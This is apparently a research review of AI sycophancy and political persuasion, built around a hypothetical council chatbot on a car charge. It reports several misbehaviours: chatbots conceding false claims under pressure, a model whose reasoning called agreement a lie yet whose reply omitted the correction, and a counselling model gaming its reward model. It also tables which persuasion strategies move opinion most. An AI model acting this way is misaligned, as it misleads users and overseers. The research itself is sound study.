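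As an example of sycophancy, suppose weekday traffic fell by 12% in a trial of the charge, and a van driver asks the council's chatbot whether the trial worked. The chatbot gives him the figure. He replies that he drove there every day and saw no difference, and it answers that traffic counters are more reliable than one person's impression. When he asks, "Are you sure?", it says that counters do miss some vehicles. He then mentions his twenty years of driving in the city, and it calls this "a good reason to doubt the figure". When he writes, "So it didn't work," it replies, "You're right, the trial didn't reduce traffic." Nothing he said after his second message was evidence about the trial. The chatbot could have acknowledged his frustration without endorsing his claim. *FIGS* (2026) reports that earlier tests of factual sycophancy did not distinguish between the two.

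Drift can look more reasonable when it happens through a series of sensible concessions. Suppose a student practises against a debating opponent instructed to defend the charge. It starts by defending a charge on every vehicle. When she brings up plumbers, it exempts work vans. When she brings up cleaners on the early shift, it moves the start to 7 a.m., and when she brings up people on low incomes, it exempts them too. On the fifth turn she mentions villages without a bus, and it suggests improving the buses first and returning to the charge in a few years. The model is now arguing her side, so she no longer has an opponent to practise against. A better fifth reply would have listed the three exemptions it had already accepted and argued that the charge was still worth having for everyone else.

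Long conversations also weaken the system prompt's influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. One suspected cause is that the prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it affects each new reply less. Fine-tuning may help. In simulated civic meetings, *Point of Order* (2025) measured how recognisable each speaker remained over a long run. Average drift on this measure was 0.128 for prompted speakers and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones, although fine-tuning reduced drift in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

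### How often models give way

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was confidently wrong and never gave in. This simulated user argued for up to 25 turns and had to make a new argument each time. In 100 of the conversations with each tested model, the opening question contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The team counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false claim in its own voice or never gave the right answer at all, which was rare in commercial models. GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed in 25% of these conversations by turn 5 and in 65% by turn 25. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 51% and 97%.

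Few real users argue for 25 turns, so the figures for later turns reflect a stress test more than ordinary use. Still, a short test can miss collapses that happen later. On questions that rested on a stereotype, GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed within five turns but had collapsed in a fifth of the conversations by turn 25.

Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a description of agreement as a lie and a plan for a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note. More training on facts about traffic lights wouldn't help such a model.

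Political questions are harder to score because many have no correct answer. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each model with simulated users on opposite sides. One user supports a claim, such as that the death penalty is justified, for five turns, and another opposes it in a separate conversation. A model that ends up agreeing with both is mirroring them.

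The team tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. The median model mirrored users on 50% of topics when they asked for its opinion, and on 79% when they argued their case without asking. According to the paper's summary, debate triggers sycophancy at two to three times the rate of direct questions, but the median rose by a factor of only 1.6. Some mirroring could be reasonable, since a listener who hears a one-sided case should move towards it. But the main arguments on both sides of the death penalty are common in training data, so hearing one side for five turns shouldn't settle the matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored its users on only 8% of topics in debates, so such high rates are avoidable.

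Users can also shift a model's position without arguing. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) replaced contested terms in political questions while keeping the substance the same. This reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones.

### Which users models agree with

If models gave way to all users equally, doing so would at least be politically neutral. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, tested whether models give way equally, using three versions of Qwen and one of Llama 3. Each model gave its view on a proposition before any discussion, then discussed it with a user for up to five turns. A panel of other language models labelled each reply as challenging, qualifying, accepting or amplifying the user's argument. The team counted accepting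 or amplifying as "adoption", and recorded a conversion when a model that began on the opposite side ended on the user's side. The panel's labels agreed closely with human labels on samples of 100 replies.

The study used two kinds of data. One came from Debate.org, a website where two people argued opposite sides of a question and readers voted for a winner. The team took 5,376 debates on politics and economics, replaced one debater with a model, and lightly edited the other debater's later messages to respond to the model. They inferred each debater's politics from a declared ideology and answers to 48 policy questions. The arguments are real, but the debaters chose their own topics and sides, so the effect of their politics is hard to separate from the effects of topic and skill.

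The other kind of data came from roughly 150,000 conversations with simulated users about the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a political quiz. The team varied each user's political orientation, expertise and style (emotional appeals, reasoned argument or pointed questions). In "persona mode", users took whichever side suited their politics. In "argument mode", the team assigned the side, so a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise as a burden on workers while a right-wing user opposed the same rise as state overreach.

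The table shows how often models adopted the user's argument on the fifth turn.

| User's politics | Debate.org | Persona mode |
|---|---|---|
| Radical Left | 37.3% | 70.9% |
| Left | 39.0% | 81.9% |
| Centre | 28.1% | 63.8% |
| Right | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Radical Right | 3.3% | 18.6% |

Adoption rose for all groups as users persisted, but the gap between Left and Right remained. In persona mode, adoption started at 48% for Left users and 9% for Radical Right users. The fifth-turn figures for Debate.org are uncertain because only 362 conversations lasted that long. If Radical Right users accounted for 2.7% of these, as they did in the whole sample, they had about ten. After adjusting for other differences between users, the team estimated the gap between Left and Right at 7.6 percentage points on Debate.org and 36.5 in persona mode.

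Much of the persona-mode gap probably reflects the positions that users defended. In argument mode, models adopted 68% of arguments for progressive positions on the fifth turn and 27% of arguments for conservative ones. When Left and Right users defended the same positions, the adjusted gap between them fell to 13.6 points. A gap also remained in reconstructed Debate.org debates, where models saw both debaters in one conversation and preferred Left participants in 61% of comparisons and Right participants in 33%. Agreement with whoever is speaking therefore doesn't fully explain the gap.

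The remaining 13.6 points are harder to interpret. The simulated users were told not to announce their politics, so the models were reacting to arguments rather than labels. Radical Right users argued from ideas such as hierarchy and ethnic nationalism, which a model may have good reason to resist whatever the policy. That explanation works less well for mainstream conservative arguments about incentives or personal responsibility. Human annotators checked that the arguments matched their assigned orientation and side, but the paper gives no score for their quality, so weaker right-wing arguments could account for part of the gap. In an extra test of one model on 50 current policy questions, Right users did as well as centrists (both about 19%), while Left users reached 35%.

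Expertise mattered less than politics. In argument mode, models adopted 51% of experts' arguments, 50% of those from moderately informed users and 41% of those from users with low expertise, who wrote a sentence or two in everyday language. The difference remained after adjusting for length. The low-expertise arguments were also shallower by design, so the result doesn't prove a bias against plain speech. A council should still check for one, because many residents write that way. Among simulated users, emotional appeals did slightly better than reasoned arguments, while on Debate.org the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

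Elbouanani and colleagues then tested whether political training data could change the pattern. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia and, separately, on the matching articles from Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. The table shows the adjusted percentage-point gap between Left and Right users in argument mode.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
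|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

According to the paper, training on Grokipedia reversed the smaller model's ordering, but the resulting gap of −1.2 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it is safer to say that the training erased the ordering. The gap also shrank somewhat after training on Wikipedia, perhaps because any further training on encyclopedia articles has some effect. The rest of the reduction after Grokipedia training, 14.4 points in the smaller model and 8.5 in the larger, is due to the difference between the two encyclopedias. None of these articles were dialogues, so a developer who adds reference material to teach a model about politics may also change which residents it agrees with.

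### Teaching a model when to change its answer

Training a model to stand firm is the obvious remedy for sycophancy, but it can make the model impossible to correct. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, proposed an early solution called persuasion-balanced training. Two small models discuss a trivia question. At each turn, the speaker writes several replies under different instructions, for example to argue from logic or emotion, or to be accepting or resistant. Each reply starts its own branch, which produces a tree of ways the discussion could have gone, up to four turns deep. The score of a reply y is

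$$s(y)=c(y)+\sum_{y'\in N(y)} s(y'),$$

where c(y) is 1 if the reply gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and N(y) is the set of replies that come directly after it.

A reply that only says "I disagree" scores nothing by itself, but it scores 2 if it leads to two correct answers. A reply that accepts the other speaker's mistake and ends the discussion scores 0. The team paired replies to the same message, balanced the pairs between cases where the model should resist and cases where it should accept, and used SFT followed by DPO to make the higher-scoring replies more likely. They compared this with training only on resistance or only on acceptance. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B when another speaker pushed it towards a wrong or a right answer.

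| Training | Pushed towards a wrong answer | Pushed towards the right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Training only on resistance didn't even improve this model's resistance, apparently because it learned in some runs to refuse to answer. In a separate "Are you sure?" test, the resist-only model's accuracy barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%. It would have scored highly on a test that counted only changes of answer.

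The balanced model mostly settled on the answer to which it already assigned the higher probability. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted 96% of its decisions. The other speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. This works for trivia, where probable answers are often true. In politics, the same rule could favour the side whose arguments were more common in the training data. The method also suits factual disputes, such as what the trial found, better than disputes over values, because a question like whether a city should charge drivers has no reference answer.

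Later researchers found the balance harder to achieve. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish unsupported yielding, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions. Yielding fell by 33 percentage points, but updating fell by about 50. Training for both resisting pressure and updating on evidence still left a trade-off in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. They also found that many of the same internal components drive both yielding and updating, which may be why suppressing one damages the other.

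The conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction may come partly from cutting models off too early. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the two behaviors became separable when small models had room to finish their reasoning. With short replies, a system prompt telling a small Qwen model not to change its answer without a reason barely changed how often it gave way (7.9% without the prompt and 7.3% with it).

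Another method, from *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), needs no training. It has the model mark which words are user pressure and which are relevant information, then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. Across five models, this cut the rate of giving in to pressure by 18.8 points more than the best competing method. It also improved how the models updated their answers in response to relevant information.

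A badly chosen measure can undo this progress. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses five-turn debates and counts an answer as aligned if it matches the model's first one. Under that rule, a model would score lower for changing its answer in response to a decisive argument on turn three.

### Rewarding a reply or a conversation

A developer must also decide whether to reward each reply or the conversation as a whole. In the student's practice debate, she might have liked every concession because it meant she had won a point. A model trained on her rating of each reply would learn to concede, and the debate would be useless even if she rated all five replies highly. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) found a similar problem in simulated five-turn conversations. Optimising each reply separately could make the whole conversation worse,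 because some replies were acceptable on their own but did harm over five turns.

Turn-by-turn rewards can work if they add up to the intended result, as the belief-change reward for simulated listeners does. User approval doesn't. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead scores a reply by where it is likely to lead:

$$R(h,y)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^{*}(h,y,f)\big].$$

Here h is the conversation so far, y is the reply, f is a simulated continuation and R* is a score for the complete conversation. 𝔼 is the average over possible continuations. For the student's fourth turn, a developer would simulate what follows another exemption and what follows a defence of the charge, then compare how much practice she gets in each case.

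*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) got the best results in emotional-support conversations by simulating two turns ahead. A shorter horizon missed delayed effects, and a longer one added noise from later replies. Political conversations may need a different horizon, particularly if the simulated users give in too easily, as Moore's prompted listeners did.

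A model trained on scores for whole conversations can also learn to exploit the scoring. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a counselling model over many turns. Its reward score kept rising, but its performance on a separate counselling test improved at first and then declined. The model had learned habits that the reward model scored too highly, such as asking several questions in one reply.

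A developer can reward consistency to prevent drift. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the assigned persona or the speaker's earlier lines. Training on this score could have kept the debating opponent on its side of the argument. It would also reward a council's chatbot for repeating a wrong bus time, so it is better suited to an assigned stance than to facts.

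### Memory and repeated use

A resident may return to the council's chatbot several times before a referendum, and the service may store summaries of her earlier visits. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of repeated use, though for relationship advice. They had 992 people talk with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. In one group, the chatbot kept nothing between sessions. In another, it received summaries of earlier conversations, and in a third, it received a profile based on a survey the person completed beforehand.

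With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Neither form of personalisation made closeness, perceived competence or perceived usefulness grow faster. But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of repeated conversations from that of, for example, answering the same survey questions every day.

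The number of personal details people shared grew faster with the chatbot that had memory, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. In a separate task, they accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation did, but no more of its impossible ones. These analyses were exploratory, so the findings need to be replicated.

Both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session. Memory can't explain this in the memory group, because the chatbot had no earlier session to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions on how to personalise may have changed the chatbot's replies.

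Unlike Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, the study did not measure political opinions. Its results still give a council reason to test the chatbot on a resident's fifth visit as well as the first, because a resident who has come to trust it may check its answers less carefully.

Remembering what a user has disclosed can also change a model's political answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through its memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers shifted towards the politics the statements implied. Two neighbours could therefore receive different accounts of the same referendum without asking for them.

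Memory can also preserve a mistake. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), simulated users repeatedly pressed a wrong answer on seven open models and then withdrew it, but the answer often kept some influence. Adding trusted evidence to the same conversation raised accuracy from 37% to 93%. If the council's chatbot stored the van driver's claim that the trial had failed, the claim could affect his next visit in the same way. The council could store only his questions and the documents that answered them, leave out any guess about his politics, and supply the trial report again each time he returned. It could test this by asking the same question from a new account and a returning one and comparing the answers.

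## How far opinion moves after a conversation

In the three UK studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with a persuading model moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Other experiments have found shifts from under 3 points to more than 20. Much of that range comes from differences in topic, participants and how researchers measured opinion, so comparisons within an experiment are usually more informative than those between experiments.

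Hackenburg's team also estimated how far a model could move people with the best combination of model, prompt, training and data about the user. They selected the most persuasive combinations separately from measuring their effects, so that chance results wouldn't inflate the estimate. The estimated effect was 15.9 points. Among people who had disagreed with the model's position at the start, it was 26.5 points, compared with 15.2 for the average conversation. This doesn't necessarily mean that opponents are easier to convince, because they also have more room to move. On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80 points, while someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10.

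### Conversation or a single message

A campaign could save effort by sending everyone the same text, so it matters how much a conversation adds. Hackenburg's team had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from a model instead of talking with it. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points, or 41%, further than reading its message. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%.

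*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reported almost no such advantage. In May 2024, the researchers recruited 3,681 Americans for two experiments, one on immigration and one on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. In the treatment groups, GPT-4 tried to persuade people away from their existing views through a generic message, a message tailored to their background, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions and introduced no arguments of its own. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

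The treatments moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The generic message moved it about as much as the debate did, and the motivational interview often moved it the least.

The limited precision of the American experiments explains much of the disagreement. They could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. If a message moves people by 3 points, a gain of 41% to 52% adds 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the experiments could easily have missed an advantage proportionally as large as the one in the UK.

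The small size of all the American effects is harder to explain, especially since everyone heard arguments against their own view. One likely reason is that the conversations lasted a few minutes at most, while Hackenburg's averaged nine. GPT-4 was also an older model, and it was prompted to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, which probably led it to give fewer facts. The topics may have mattered too, since many Americans have firm views on immigration, while Hackenburg's 707 issues included many that people seldom think about.

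Moving people's opinions towards the other side did not reliably make them respect that side more. Respect for opponents rose significantly only in the two groups that had conversations about schools, where GPT-4 often argued directly for tolerance.

### Elections and a ballot measure

Opinions about well-known politicians should be harder to shift than opinions about policy details. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They asked 2,306 Americans which policy issue or personal quality mattered most to them in a candidate, then randomly assigned each person to a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a three-round conversation.

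Conversations with chatbots that favoured a candidate moved preferences by about 3 points. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model shifted likely Trump voters by 3.9 points after about six minutes. It describes the chatbots as trained to favour a candidate, but the researchers only prompted them, so the effect did not require fine-tuning.

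The team also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. After the conversation, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points in the pro-Harris group, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points in the pro-Trump group. These figures compare answers before and after the conversation, because nobody in this experiment talked with a neutral model. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable. People who had talked with the pro-Harris model were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked with the pro-Trump model. But that gap combines the opposing effects of both models, so it overstates the effect of either model alone.

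Effects were much larger in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Among people who did not initially support the candidate the model argued for, stated vote choice moved by about 10 percentage points. The largest shifts were in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, where support moved by about 10 to 23 points depending on people's starting views. That experiment had only 501 participants, including 99 strong opponents, so the estimates for each group are imprecise.

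In the peer review reports, which *Nature* published with the authors' replies, one reviewer objected that the team had tested many outcomes without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. The authors replied that they had registered their main outcomes in advance, that the Canadian and Polish experiments repeated the key results, and that such corrections change significance tests but not the estimated effects. This is a good defence of the main results but a weaker one of secondary findings, such as a difference between conversations about policy and about personality that was only just significant (p = 0.038).

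Another reviewer pointed out that a committed supporter's move from 100 to 98 would not affect an election. The researchers replied that some people did change their stated vote. They could not say whether anyone actually voted differently, because for ethical reasons they had told participants the study's purpose before election day to avoid affecting the result.

A third concern was that the researchers had written unusually careful instructions. In Poland, the team therefore gave one version of the model no advice on how to persuade. That version was 1.8 points less persuasive than the one with detailed instructions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the margin of error includes differences of up to 6 points, so careful instructions may still help.

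When the reviewers also asked why the American effect was so much smaller than the others, the authors suggested that voters had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. The psychedelics result fits this explanation, since the same approach worked well in the United States on a less familiar question. But the presidential race was also more polarised than the ballot measure, and these experiments can't separate the effect of polarisation from that of familiarity.

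Across the experiments, opinions shifted more among people who trusted AI and less among those who were heavily involved in politics. There was also some evidence of smaller shifts among older people.

### Differences between models

Most of these experiments did not directly compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Chen and colleagues did so in their August 2025 experiment with 12,988 participants. A chatbot arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

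On the minimum wage, the chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points. The video failed to play, so the team estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting the result of an earlier experiment to match the new sample. The tuition comparison is therefore more reliable. In both cases the chatbot also had much more time to persuade people, with a median of seven turns and 614 words. A campaign would have to weigh the larger effect against the difficulty of getting people to talk for that long.

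In November 2025, the team retested Grok 4 and tested three newer models on another 6,157 people. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view of a policy. The table shows the persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Model | Overall | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
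| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

On the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise, Claude scored 16.7 and Grok 10.7, each with a margin of error of just under 3 points. Claude's lead over Grok is therefore probably real, but its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 is too small to rely on. Earlier versions of most of these models ranked in a similar order in August, which makes a lasting difference between companies more plausible.

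All four models did better when arguing for the policy, which was the more liberal position on both issues. The models may argue better for liberal positions, or the people who heard those arguments, who had started out opposed to the policy, may have been easier to move. Randomly assigning the side the model argues, regardless of the person's view, would help separate the two explanations.

Larger models also tend to be more persuasive. Hackenburg's team estimated that ten times as much pretraining computation adds about 1.6 points, less than half the 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, which the team believed to be the same size.

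### AI against skilled human persuaders

Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, according to a 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Huang and Wang. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text with an AI model or a person, without being told which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

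The human persuaders ranged from random members of an online panel to professionals. One group had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows each group's persuasive effect and the AI models' lead over it, both in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

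| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No human in the first two experiments clearly matched the AI. The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the models averaged 13.9. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

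In eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could have been chance.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it shifted opinion about as much as the coached debaters did. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

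This suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time available, not from choosing words better. The restricted AI also held longer conversations, averaging 6.4 turns to the coached debaters' 4.7, so it still wrote about a quarter more words in total. The debaters may therefore have been slightly more persuasive per word. But a chatbot in ordinary use doesn't have the restricted AI's limits, so it could still persuade more effectively than a campaign's human volunteers.

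The contest favored the AI in some ways. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, which probably slowed them down. They also had to persuade strangers by text, without the face-to-face contact a canvasser usually has or the years of trust a friend can draw on. The results apply to text conversations between strangers, and people may be more persuasive in other settings.

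### How much of the effect lasts

Most of the change fades, but some can last for months. In Hackenburg's first UK study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, about a third remained after 41 days.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts, in which 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders', so the AI's larger immediate effect did not fade proportionally faster.

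Opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank by 60% every month, about 1% of it would be left after five months. The AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points is well above that, though the uncertainty range is 0.4 to 3.3 points. The comparison is rough because the 60% loss in the first month comes from a different experiment with an older model.

Timing therefore matters to a campaign. A conversation about the car charge in the week before a referendum could still have most of its effect on polling day, while one held the previous winter would have little effect left. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it, but these experiments did not test that.

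The follow-up also makes it less likely that participants were just being polite to the researchers. Politeness is unlikely to last ten months, so at least part of the change was probably real, though some of the much larger immediate effect may have been politeness.

### Changing minds and prompting action

People can come to favour a policy and still do nothing about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore measured what people did in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

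People who talked with a persuading model were more likely to sign a petition than people who had a non-political chat, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave the petition's organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment.

The prompts and models that changed attitudes most did not tend to produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

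However, these correlations are very uncertain because they are based on so few data points. A standard calculation puts the first between about −0.5 and 0.5 and the second between about −0.6 and 0.8, so a moderate link could exist. They also compare experimental conditions rather than individuals, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

Other results from the same experiments are more convincing. A prompt that told the model to argue from information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes, but of the eight strategies it produced the smallest increase in signatures (16.2 points). A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies produced the largest (23.7 points). Attitudes also changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. An advocate for the car charge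 could therefore succeed without changing anyone's opinion, by finding residents who already like the idea and asking them to write to the council.

AI also persuaded people to donate more money than professional canvassers did. In the last of their four experiments, the researchers who ran the contest with experts gave participants a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either.

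Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus take little effort or money, so these results provide little evidence about whether a conversation would change someone's vote or lead them to donate regularly.

### Models that lean without being asked to persuade

A model can also shift people's opinions without being instructed to. The ordinary chatbots in *DeliberationBench* shifted opinions on policy proposals without being given a side to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two more studies as evidence that everyday conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views. *Hidden Persuaders* by Potter and colleagues (2024) examines how models' political leanings influence voters, and a study by Yousefi and Madsen examines chatbots that are not prompted to persuade.

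Accurate, balanced information can change minds, so a shift in opinion doesn't prove that a model is slanted. Suppose a balanced explanation of the car charge raises support by 4 points because residents had not known that the money would pay for buses. A slanted explanation, which leaves out the cost to people without a bus service, raises it by 7. The slant accounts for 3 of those points, but a study that compared the slanted model only with a chat about cooking would measure an effect of 7 points. Measuring unintended influence properly requires comparison with a balanced model, which again raises the problem of deciding what counts as balanced.

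Even a small slant could matter if it were consistent and the assistant were widely used, because it would push everyone who asked about the subject in the same direction, and few of them would be on their guard. When two opposing campaigns both use persuasive chatbots, their effects partly cancel out.

### What paid, attentive participants do to the estimates

Nearly all these figures come from people who signed up for paid online studies. Payment gets people to start a conversation they might otherwise ignore, and a survey page has few distractions. Many seemed interested once they had started. Hackenburg's UK participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. But people who sign up for these studies may be more open to talking with a chatbot than the average voter, and in the election experiments, people who trusted AI shifted their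 opinions further.

Nature Asia notes that people in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have made some more resistant and others more willing to go along with it, so it could have raised or lowered the measured effect. Participants also heard only one side, whereas voters in a real campaign would soon hear a reply.

These problems affect the absolute sizes of the shifts more than most of the comparisons. The AI and the debaters faced the same kind of participant, so a more distracted audience would probably have lowered both scores. The advantage of conversation over a single message is less certain outside a survey, because many people would glance at a short text about the car charge, but far fewer would spend nine minutes discussing it with a machine. If a conversation moved opinion by 10 points and one resident in twenty took part, average opinion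 in the city would move by half a point.

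## Why the models persuade, and what happens to accuracy

An AI model lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited its speed and message length, apparently because it could no longer fit as much material into a conversation. In their UK studies, Hackenburg and colleagues measured that material as information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes per conversation. They found that methods that made models more persuasive usually raised this number and often made the claims less accurate.

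### Counting and checking claims

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that evidence could support or refute, such as "weekday traffic fell by 12% in the trial", but not "drivers should pay their way". Hackenburg's team used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 of these claims from the 668,823 messages their models had sent. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The team counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

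To test this method, two professional fact-checkers did the same work on 198 messages. GPT-4o's results correlated with the average of the two professionals' results at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. The professionals' results correlated with each other at 0.78 and 0.67. Averaging two people's answers removes some of their individual errors, which raises GPT-4o's correlations a little, but GPT-4o still agreed with each professional about as well as they agreed with each other.

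All 198 messages in the test came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models in the studies, so the team didn't check how well the method works on a less accurate model. The team also chose messages evenly spread from low to high accuracy, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The correlation would have been the same if GPT-4o had rated every claim 10 points too low, so differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

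### Eight persuasion strategies

Each persuading model received one of eight prompts at random. The table shows how much more or less persuasive models were with each prompt than with a basic prompt, averaged across the studies. It also shows how many claims models made with each prompt in the third study.

| Strategy | Main instruction | Effect compared with basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
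|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about individuals | −0.02 | 6.9 |
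| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the user's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Compared with the control group, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt, which moved it by 8.34. Telling the model to use moral reframing or deep canvassing moved opinion less than giving it no strategy.

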